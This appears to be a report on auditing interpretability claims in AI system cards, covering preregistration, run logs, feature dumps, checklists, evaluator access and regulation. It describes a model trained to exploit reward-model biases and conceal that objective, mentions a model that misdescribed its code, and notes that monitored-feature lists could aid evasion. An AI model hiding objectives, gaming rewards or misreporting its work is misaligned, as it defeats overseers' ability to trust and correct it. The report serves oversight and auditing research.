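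Some interpretability researchers already preregister their work. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) predicted that holonomy, roughly how much a model's activation space twists around a point, would be greater along the directions of active features. Richards fixed the analysis and the rules for each verdict before seeing the measurements from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy was instead about a quarter lower than in the main comparison group. Without a registered plan, Richards could have presented this as the expected result, or changed the analysis until the reversal disappeared. Following the rules, Richards also left one prediction undecided because the groups it compared were too different in another respect. The cause of the reversal is still unknown, but the study shows that one independent researcher can preregister a test on sparse autoencoder features.

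### Testing analysts who don't know the answer

Blinding is another way to keep a preferred answer from influencing the analysis. In its simplest form, a colleague removes the labels that show which transcripts came from the steered model, and the analyst sees them only after settling the exclusions and thresholds. Hofman and colleagues did something similar by giving their students training data with the outcomes shuffled. The students could look for missing values and odd distributions, but couldn't see what predicted depression. Blinding is less useful if steering makes the text strange enough for the analyst to recognize.

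Auditing games apply the same idea to a whole investigation. One team trains a model with a hidden problem, and other teams try to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained it on synthetic documents describing an invented academic study, which listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why.

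Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered the objective, using tools that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. The teams were also looking for a planted problem, which may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. The game tests the investigators and their tools, so a developer would still need a separate analysis for any claim about its released model.

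Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. Agents with an activation verbalizer could identify the hidden objective even without the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the researchers who built the agents' tools knew the answer. They trained the verbalizer on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose in an unfamiliar model, so the agents' success rate may overstate how well they would do in a real audit.

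The researchers also changed the grading rules, because the earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the automated grader until it agreed with them, and froze it before applying it to every run. Freezing the grader was good practice. But the new rules were likely to favor the tool they were testing, so it would have been useful to report scores under the old rules too.

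A developer could avoid both problems by having an outside team prepare the models, and by fixing the layer and grading rules before receiving the models. Some of the models should have no hidden objective, because otherwise investigators who always reported one would never raise a false alarm.

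## Requesting the full set of features and a log of every analysis

Preregistration does not cover most of the work behind a system card, because researchers explore many features and settings before they know which claims to test. A reviewer can judge that exploratory work only from records. A feature dump gives the reviewer every feature, with its statistics and activating examples, including features not shown in the report. A run log lists every analysis, including those the report omits.

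### What the records should contain

A useful feature dump has an entry for every feature in the dictionary. This hypothetical entry is for a feature that a developer left out of its report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Feature 20,417 of the 1-million-feature dictionary |
| Firing rate | Active on 3 in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text |
| Examples | Ten random texts from each fifth of the activation range |
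| Label | "Concealing a mistake", with earlier labels and their dates |
| Label score | 0.81, against 0.74 for a random direction |
| Measured effect | Suppressing it cuts false reports of success from 9 to 6 percent |
| Activity in the report's own transcripts | Active in 70 of 1,000, with the value at every token |

The firing rate matters because a feature that almost never fires will be inactive in nearly every audit, whatever the model does. Large dictionaries also contain many dead features, which never fire. They made up about 65 percent of the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, but 2 percent of the smallest. A dictionary can therefore cover much less than its advertised size suggests.

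The activations on the report's own transcripts are the most valuable item, because a reviewer can use them to redo every later step of the analysis. The developer should add activations on ordinary transcripts and on known lies for comparison. The files would be manageable. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, so 1,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each would produce at most about 1.5 billion nonzero values, or 12 gigabytes at eight bytes per value. Measuring effects takes much more computing because the developer has to run the model again for each feature, so a reviewer can reasonably limit that request to features related to the claim, plus a random sample for comparison.

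The equivalent of the full set of features is a probe's score at every token, or every description an activation verbalizer produced for those transcripts.

A run log needs an entry for each specification the researchers tried, with its date, its result and the reason for any exclusion. The three entries below are hypothetical examples for a steering study.

| Run | Date | Specification | Result | In the report? |
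|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | October 2 | Subtract the feature's typical activation | No change in lying | Yes |
| 15 | October 2 | Subtract three times its maximum | Lying falls from 9 to 5 percent | No, "incoherent output" |
| 16 | October 3 | As in run 15, with a different judge | Crashed | No |

Each log entry should link to the complete settings and code. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give an example of why in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a third found that both were partly right but not comparable because of how the researchers had run their experiments. Lan and colleagues propose auditing systems that trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. A simple version would print the run number beside every result in a system card.

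### A worked example

Suppose a developer shows three deception features in a report and says the main one was active in 12 of 1,000 audit transcripts. The developer also reports six steering experiments in which suppressing that feature did not change how often the model lied. A reviewer receives the full set of features and the log of every analysis.

The reviewer first collects every feature that matches the concept. Some labels will be wrong, so besides searching them for words like "deception" and "concealment", the reviewer looks for features that are much more active on known lies than on matched honest answers. This produces 40 features. The three displayed features rank 22nd, 31st and 38th by the share of known lies that activate them. The log may contain an innocent explanation, such as a rule to display the three features with the best label scores. That rule would be neutral but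 poorly suited to a claim about the absence of lying, which needs the features that detect lies best.

Next, the reviewer looks for near-duplicates, which are features whose directions nearly coincide with that of a displayed feature. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The feature for concealing a mistake has a similarity of 0.8 to the main deception feature. The main feature was active in 12 audit transcripts and the concealment feature in 70, but only four transcripts activated both, so the total is $12 + 70 - 4 = 78$ transcripts. Feature splitting can produce such pairs, and counting only one of the features can miss most of the activity. The reviewer still has to read the 70 transcripts, since the model may have been openly admitting its mistakes.

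The reviewer can also recompute the flagged share at other thresholds. If a share $p$ of transcripts contain lies, the feature flags a share $s$ of those and a share $a$ of honest transcripts, the total share flagged is $f = sp + a(1-p)$. Rearranging this gives an estimate of how common lying is:

$$p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

| Threshold | Ordinary transcripts flagged ($a$) | Known lies flagged ($s$) | Audit transcripts flagged ($f$) | Estimated share with lies ($p$) |
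|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (reported) | 0.1% | 15% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 38% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 62% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 81% | 10.5% | 7.2% |

The flagged share varies almost ninefold across the four thresholds, but each threshold gives an estimate that the model lied in about 7 percent of transcripts. The developer's 1.2 percent is the correct share of transcripts flagged, but it greatly underestimates how often the model lied. The 7 percent estimate assumes that the ordinary transcripts contain no lies and that the known lies resemble those in the audit. If the audit contains subtler lies than the known ones, the true share is higher.

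Finally, the reviewer compares the number of analyses run with the number reported. The log contains 24 steering experiments on the main feature. Lying did not change in 15 of them and changed in the other nine. All six experiments in the report come from the 15. If the developer had picked six at random, this would have happened only about 4 percent of the time, so the selection probably depended on the results. There could be a good reason for this, such as excluding all nine for incoherent output. In that case, the reviewer should apply the same coherence test to the six reported experiments. If some of them fail, the developer used the rule selectively.

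Reviewers also have researcher degrees of freedom, and a hostile reviewer could present only chance matches. Reviewers should therefore choose their search terms, similarity cut-off and thresholds before opening the files. They should also run the same search for a harmless concept to see how many matches it produces.

### What complete records still miss

The full set of features from one dictionary cannot show which features other dictionaries would have contained. If the dictionary has no feature for some rare kind of lie, the reviewer won't find one even if the developer releases every entry. As a partial check, the reviewer can ask how much of each activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. If the unexplained part is larger for known lies than for matched honest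 answers, the dictionary may be missing something relevant to lying.

A log can omit early trials if, for example, a researcher tries a dozen prompts in a notebook and starts logging only with the one that worked. The developer can at least make later deletions detectable by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one and sending the latest hash to an outsider every day. Removing an entry would then break the chain of hashes. A reviewer can look for unlogged runs by comparing the log with the computing cluster's records. If the log accounts for 600 GPU-hours and the cluster recorded 1,000 for the project, the developer should explain the other 400. This comparison won't catch analyses of stored activations, which need hardly any computing and are the easiest to repeat until something looks good.

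A very large release can also make the relevant features hard to find. Reading 12 million live features at ten seconds each would take one person about 16 years of full-time work, yet a developer could hand them all over as unsorted text and truthfully claim full disclosure. The reviewer should ask for a searchable format and a separate list of the features related to each claim.

### Why developers withhold records, and what they can offer instead

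Templeton and colleagues explain that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. They did not report the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that the company withholds some safety-relevant information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

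The example texts and firing rates in a complete feature dump could reveal what is in the training data. If the examples come from real conversations, they may also contain users' private information. A list of monitored features and their thresholds could help someone write prompts that avoid detection. Publishing the feature directions is less risky for a closed model, since nobody can steer a model without access to its activations. Labeling millions of features and measuring their effects also costs money. The disclosure risks are good reasons not to publish a complete dump, but much weaker reasons not to show it to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement.

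If the developer won't hand over everything, the reviewer can choose a random sample. This works well for claims about features in general. If 30 of 300 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the error rate for the whole dictionary is probably between 7 and 14 percent. Random samples are nearly useless for claims that a kind of feature is absent. If five features in a million contradict the report, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 0.5 percent chance of including any of them.

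For claims of absence, it is better for the reviewer to write queries that the developer runs. For example, a query could count the features that are active on at least 30 percent of the known lies, then count the audit transcripts in which each of those features was active. The results are mostly counts, so they expose little text. The reviewer has to trust the developer to run the queries correctly, but can include some with known answers as a check.

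A hashed commitment prevents the developer from editing entries after learning which ones the reviewer wants. The developer hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it gives to the reviewer in advance. The developer can later prove that an entry belongs to the original dump by revealing the entry and one hash from each level. For a dictionary of about a million features, that takes 20 hashes. The other entries stay secret if each contains some random characters. The method can't show that the original entries were accurate.

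The remaining option is on-site access, where reviewers examine the records on the developer's machines and the developer checks what they publish. Outside evaluators have focused on this option in 2026.

### What outside evaluators asked for and received in 2026

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's list of nonpublic evidence includes no feature activations or run logs, although Anthropic's case relied partly on interpretability investigations. For a review the year before, METR (2025) also received unredacted sample data from alignment assessments, which is closer to a partial release of the raw data.

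Two facts that belong in a run log were missing from the report, and METR learned of them only by questioning Anthropic in private correspondence. Anthropic's automated scan for bad incentives in its training environments had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Staff had checked those environments by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also told METR that its tests of covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at these tasks than the published results suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's covert abilities but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in other experiments.

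Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but not where something has been omitted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of another Anthropic report, which had no specific redactions for METR to assess but relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. METR published this review alongside its original one, which covers the report as METR first received it, and recommends that readers consult the original. Keeping both versions lets readers see what changed under review.

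Reviewers have found it easier to get access to models than to get complete records. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Other reviews had much less material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but made no redactions.

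Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It points out that tests of the final snapshot could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. By the same reasoning, a run log should start well before the final snapshot exists. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, under terms agreed in advance.

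In October, Anthropic began giving METR what it calls employee-like access. Six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first resulting report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on METR's word. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is the kind readers most need to see for themselves.

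On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. METR can sample snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze model internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as essential that Apollo has such rights to explain the limits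 of its work.

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will publish a useful log of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a few models, selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, however, so an unfavorable result about one would reach the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee but not the public.

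OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the promise.

### AI agents as analysts

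AI agents can now run interpretability studies, which makes run logs more necessary and easier to keep. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component of a known circuit does. In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. Over six tasks it made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 per component analysis. The researchers ran each analysis three times and grouped the components by function five times per run, which gave 15 groupings for each task. They reported averages, but a developer could publish only the most convincing grouping without disclosing the other 14.

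The agent specifies the tool it wants and why, and separate software runs the tool and returns the output. That software can automatically record every call, along with the reason the agent gave before it saw the result. Human researchers seldom keep such a record. The log should come from the software, not the agent's summary, because models can misdescribe their work, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with its code.

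Even a complete log of an agent's calls can mislead. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model had memorized the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that already expects an answer may run experiments that add little evidence for it, and the log will still look like a careful investigation. Developers can reduce this risk by testing agents on unpublished circuits.

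Agents can also help reviewers check labels. Earlier researchers had labeled one component of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the component on 150 texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. A reviewer could have an agent test every label that a safety claim depends on.

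An agent could read the full set of features far faster than a person. The reviewer can estimate how much it misses by taking some features known to respond to lies, removing their labels, mixing them in with the other entries, and counting how many the agent finds. If it finds 18 of 20, a search that turns up no other deception features is fairly informative about lies of that kind. The reviewer should also log these searches, because an agent can try hundreds of queries in an afternoon and return only the most alarming result.

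## Using a reporting checklist for interpretability claims

Full records are a lot to ask of a developer, whereas a checklist might take a day or two to fill in. Medical journals have used checklists since the 1990s, so there is some evidence about how well they work.

### Checklists that already exist

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment to each answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 87 percent of submissions claimed to define their measures and statistics clearly, yet 36 percent marked error bars as not applicable. Only 9 percent listed theory as their main subject, so many of the 36 percent probably had results that needed error bars. About a third of reviewers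 found the answers useful. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to do better, but Pineau and colleagues caution that the topic or the reviewers' expectations could explain this.

NeurIPS authors still fill in a later version of the checklist. Its first question is whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026), an interpretability paper, answers "yes" and explains that both are well aligned with its methods. According to the guidelines under the question, reviewers will not take a "no" well, so a "yes" is almost worthless as evidence. A useful item would require a number or a file instead.

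The Minimum Reporting Checklist from van der Ben and colleagues comes closer to this. It covers the scores that language models give to explanations of features, and has five fields:

- **Corpus:** the name, size and subject matter of the text collection.
- **Sampling:** how many activating examples the researchers used and how they chose them, such as the top ten from a pool of 100.
- **Draws:** the number of independent random draws. Researchers who made only one should acknowledge this as a limitation.
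- **Explainer:** the name and version of the model that wrote the explanations.
- **Stability:** the reliability coefficient, the overlap between top-ranked features, or both.

The last item is the Stability Check from Van der Ben and colleagues. A developer repeats the scoring several times, changing only one factor, by default the random draw. To pass, the scores need a reliability coefficient of at least 0.5 and at least twice the overlap expected by chance. They describe passing as a minimum condition that doesn't guarantee validity. Checking that the explanations have similar wording can't replace this test, because the wording stayed similar even when scores varied a lot.

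The checklist still lets a developer report results selectively. In the researchers' own experiment on Pythia, the detection scores passed the overlap test for the top ten features but failed it for the top twenty, and failed the reliability test. A developer could report only the top-ten overlap and still complete every field truthfully. A reviewer should ask for both overlap and reliability, and fix the number of top features in advance. The checklist also has no field for the layer, the model that scored the explanations, or the number of features the researchers searched.

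*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers a much longer list, based on a review of 52 papers about AI evaluation. Most of its items concern tests of a model's behavior, but several suit interpretability. One is a verifiable plan written before anyone builds the evaluation. The plan should specify the level of access, whether to the model's outputs only, its weights or its internal activations. It should also give the criteria for selecting or excluding tasks, so that nobody justifies those choices after seeing the results. A separate item is a protocol, registered before anyone runs the evaluation, with the hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules. Other items cover researcher degrees of freedom, departures from the protocol, unreported runs on earlier versions of the model, and the risk that evaluations with unwelcome results go unpublished.

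The researchers also built a website that fills in part of each card from public sources. The field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. The software may have missed some information, so an empty field doesn't prove that nobody preregistered. Reuel and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark, and experts are still discussing which items should become a standard.

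In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose five disclosures for causal claims about a model's internals. Researchers would state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the causal inference, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu argue that a good score on a test doesn't replace these disclosures. A circuit can reproduce a behavior well without being the part of the model that normally produces it.

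Even a sensible checklist item can be hard to grade. Two people used Lin and Liu's rubric to judge whether 30 papers disclosed their assumptions, working mainly from the abstracts. They agreed on only 57 percent of the papers, partly because they differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counted as disclosure.

### What continuous review would add

A form filled in once can't account for flaws that researchers discover later. Lan and colleagues propose continuous review, in which researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time, even criticism of a single graph. When a problem recurs, researchers would draft a guideline, debate the evidence for it and revise it as methods change, much as editors revise a Wikipedia page. Experts would verify the guidelines, and professional auditors could then use them.

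Lan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imaginary audit of a model that reads descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible. They alter the symptoms in a description, copy in a component's activation from the original version, and measure how much the probability of the label "urgent" recovers. The auditors find nothing wrong with the prompts or the baselines and can reproduce the main graphs. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent", and recalculate the results as

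$$\Delta\ell = z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{non-urgent}),$$

where $z$ is the score a model gives a word before converting its scores into probabilities. Several components that had looked important turn out to have little effect, or a negative one.

For example, suppose that "urgent" and "non-urgent" each start with a probability of 30 percent, and other words share the remaining 40 percent. Copying in an activation raises both labels to 45 percent. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but the model is no closer to choosing it over "non-urgent", and $\Delta\ell$ is still zero. A checklist with a field for the metric wouldn't have been enough to catch this, because the researchers could truthfully have entered "probability of the urgent label", and someone would still have needed to know why that was a poor choice.

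Continuous review could also let reviewers check old claims against new findings. For example, after Noël showed that different dictionaries lead researchers to measure at different tokens, reviewers could have added a question about token position and asked it of developers who had already published their system cards.

The proposal is still untested, and the platform has no community of users yet. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, and that the guidelines should be tested before anyone relies on them. For example, in their own demonstration, a language model compared a written explanation of a circuit with ten criteria and passed it on eight, including "not cherry-picked". But a description written by the researchers can't establish that, because it need not mention the examples they left out. With closed models, outsiders can post criticisms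 but can't rerun the analysis.

### Whether checklists work

The best evidence on reporting checklists comes from CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized medical trials. Its items include how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and which outcomes they planned to measure. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarizes a systematic review of whether trial reports are more complete when journals endorse the checklist. The review covered 50 studies and more than 16,000 trials, and endorsement was associated with better reporting on 22 of 25 items, according to *Simple decision-tree tool to facilitate author identification of reporting guidelines during submission*.

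This is encouraging, but journals that endorse CONSORT may also have better editors or attract more careful authors. Journals can also endorse CONSORT without requiring authors to use it. In a survey of 168 leading medical journals cited in the same paper, 106 mentioned CONSORT in their instructions. Of those, 42 percent told authors they must use it, and 38 percent required a completed checklist.

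*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting of randomised trials* (2016) reports a less favorable result from a randomized experiment at journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require authors to submit the checklist. Some authors received a checklist tailored to their trial, which they had to return to the editor, while others received only a tool for drawing a flow diagram. Papers in the checklist group reported an average of 51 percent of the relevant items, compared with 47 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

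Compliance also varies by item. In *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19*, 127 publications met 52.4 percent of the CONSORT items on average, and individual publications ranged from 8.6 to 86.1 percent. While 94.5 percent adequately described their objectives, only 3.1 percent did so for how the researchers had put the random assignment into practice, which readers need to know to judge whether anyone could have influenced which patients got which treatment. Developers could easily complete an interpretability checklist just as unevenly, describing the model and the layer carefully but the features they searched and dropped only vaguely.

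The main weakness of checklists is that authors can give false answers. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) compared authors' checklists with their published papers and found inconsistencies. At NeurIPS, authors reported providing code for about 40 percent of submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 percent of those submissions. Some reviewers may have missed the code, and Pineau and colleagues treat the accuracy of authors' answers as an open question. A reviewer can check for code by opening a file, but can't check an answer like "we tried three prompt sets" unless the developer also provides a run log.

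### A short checklist for a developer's claim

The checklist below combines items from these proposals with requests from earlier sections. It has no yes-or-no questions, and nearly every answer includes something a reviewer can inspect. A developer who considers an item inapplicable should explain why.

| Item | What the developer reports | What the developer attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the claim is about existence, frequency, absence or cause | The exact sentence from the system card |
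| Access | The model snapshot, and who could see its activations | A hash of the weights |
| Plan | The date of the plan and every departure from it | The plan, with an outside timestamp |
| Specification | Layer, dictionary, threshold, prompts, token position, steering strength and judge | The settings and code |
| Search | How many features, prompt sets and settings the researchers tried, and how they chose which to display | Run numbers from the log |
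| Stability | Results for repeated draws and for other reasonable specifications | The result of every draw and specification |
| Baseline | How random features or directions score on the same test | The random features' scores |
| Detection | The share of known cases caught and of ordinary transcripts flagged | The test transcripts |
| Counts | Numerator, denominator, unit, ambiguous cases and effect size; for two tools, how many cases only one flagged | The full distribution of scores |
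| Assumption | The assumption most likely to fail, and what would remain of the claim without it | The result of at least one test of it |

For the stability item, the developer could report the modal share from Mahale's filing rule and the same share for random circuits or features.

Templeton and colleagues claimed that a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge and influences the model's behavior. Their claim is a good test case for three items on the checklist.

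They do well on the specification item, at least for steering. They disclosed that they steered at ten times the feature's maximum activation, so a reader can tell that the setting was extreme.

The developers described their search and acknowledged picking an easy case, which satisfies the checklist's search item for a claim about one feature. To claim that no deception feature was active, they would also need to report how many features and prompt sets they tried.

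The paper falls short on the assumption item. Lin and Liu, who audited it along with nine other interpretability papers, found no explicit statement of its assumptions and no test that could have proved its causal claims wrong. One assumption they identify is that the dictionary recovers the model's own features, not just one of many possible ways to divide up the model's activations. They cite later work in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one.

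If that assumption fails, adding that direction still changed what Claude wrote, but the evidence would no longer show that the feature is the model's own unit for representing the bridge. That mistake would matter little for a bridge, but a developer would be relying on the same assumption if they suppressed one "deception" feature and concluded that the model could no longer deceive.

Lin and Liu's verdict is somewhat harsh. Templeton and colleagues' comparison of three dictionary sizes is evidence about this assumption, though they didn't present it as a test. The verdict also came from a single coder, and the ten papers were not a random sample. Lin and Liu make at least one factual mistake, describing an earlier Anthropic study as about GPT-2 when it used a small one-layer model. Reviewers who fill in a checklist for someone else's work should let the developer correct their answers.

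### What each remedy would reveal

The table below compares the checklist with the other remedies, assuming the developer carries out each one properly. "Reveals" means a reviewer could establish from the material that the problem occurred, and "hints" means the material would give the reviewer a reason to ask about it.

| Form of favorable presentation | Preregistration | Feature dump | Run log | Multiverse analysis | Checklist |
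|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flattering unit or denominator | Hints | Reveals | Hints | Hints | Reveals |
| A cut-off chosen after seeing the results | Reveals | Hints | Hints | Hints | Hints |
| An early snapshot used in place of the released model | Reveals | Misses | Reveals | Hints | Reveals |
| Hand-picked features | Hints | Reveals | Hints | Hints | Hints |
| Examples chosen because two tools agreed | Hints | Reveals | Hints | Misses | Reveals |
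| Doubts about a tool only after unwelcome results | Hints | Misses | Reveals | Hints | Hints |
| An effect reported without its size | Hints | Hints | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals |
| "Not found" presented as "absent" | Hints | Hints | Misses | Hints | Reveals |
| Unfavorable analyses left out | Hints | Misses | Reveals | Hints | Hints |
| A false answer or invented number | Misses | Hints | Hints | Misses | Misses |

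The marks are judgments, and some depend on details. For example, the feature dump reveals a flattering denominator only if it includes activations for the report's own transcripts. A run log can show a late change of cut-off only if the researchers ran the analysis with more than one cut-off. Preregistration gets many "hints" because it covers only the analyses someone thought to plan.

The checklist is most useful when a report simply leaves out a number. It can't expose a developer who gives false answers, and those answers would also hide most of what the checklist is meant to reveal. A reviewer with limited time could use the completed form to decide which attachments to inspect. They could start with those for the search and detection items, where vague answers could hide the most.

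### Whether any law requires this

As of December 2026, no rule in force in the European Union or California specifically requires developers to preregister interpretability analyses, log all of them, or disclose the features they left out. EU and California laws do impose some broader reporting duties.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the authorities on request. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, including its criteria, its metrics and how the provider identifies limitations. A developer could meet these requirements by describing only the analyses it chose to rely on, and the public has no right to see the documentation.

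The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. The code's safety chapter comes closest to the remedies discussed here. Signatories must evaluate models rigorously and send the EU's AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing flattering examples, but if 2 percent of transcripts contradict the developer's account, five samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. The AI Office can request more samples, but the requirement covers the model's inputs and outputs, not its activations.

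The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They include the documentation duty behind Mahale's proposal and a duty under Article 13 to make systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Lan and colleagues point out that the required level of transparency is unclear. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

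California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If they redact anything, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But developers can choose which analyses to include in the summary, and the duty to explain redactions doesn't cover results they never put in the document.

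SB 53 also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This could cover a selective account that misleads even though every sentence in it is true. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer who sincerely preferred one defensible threshold to another would probably be exempt.
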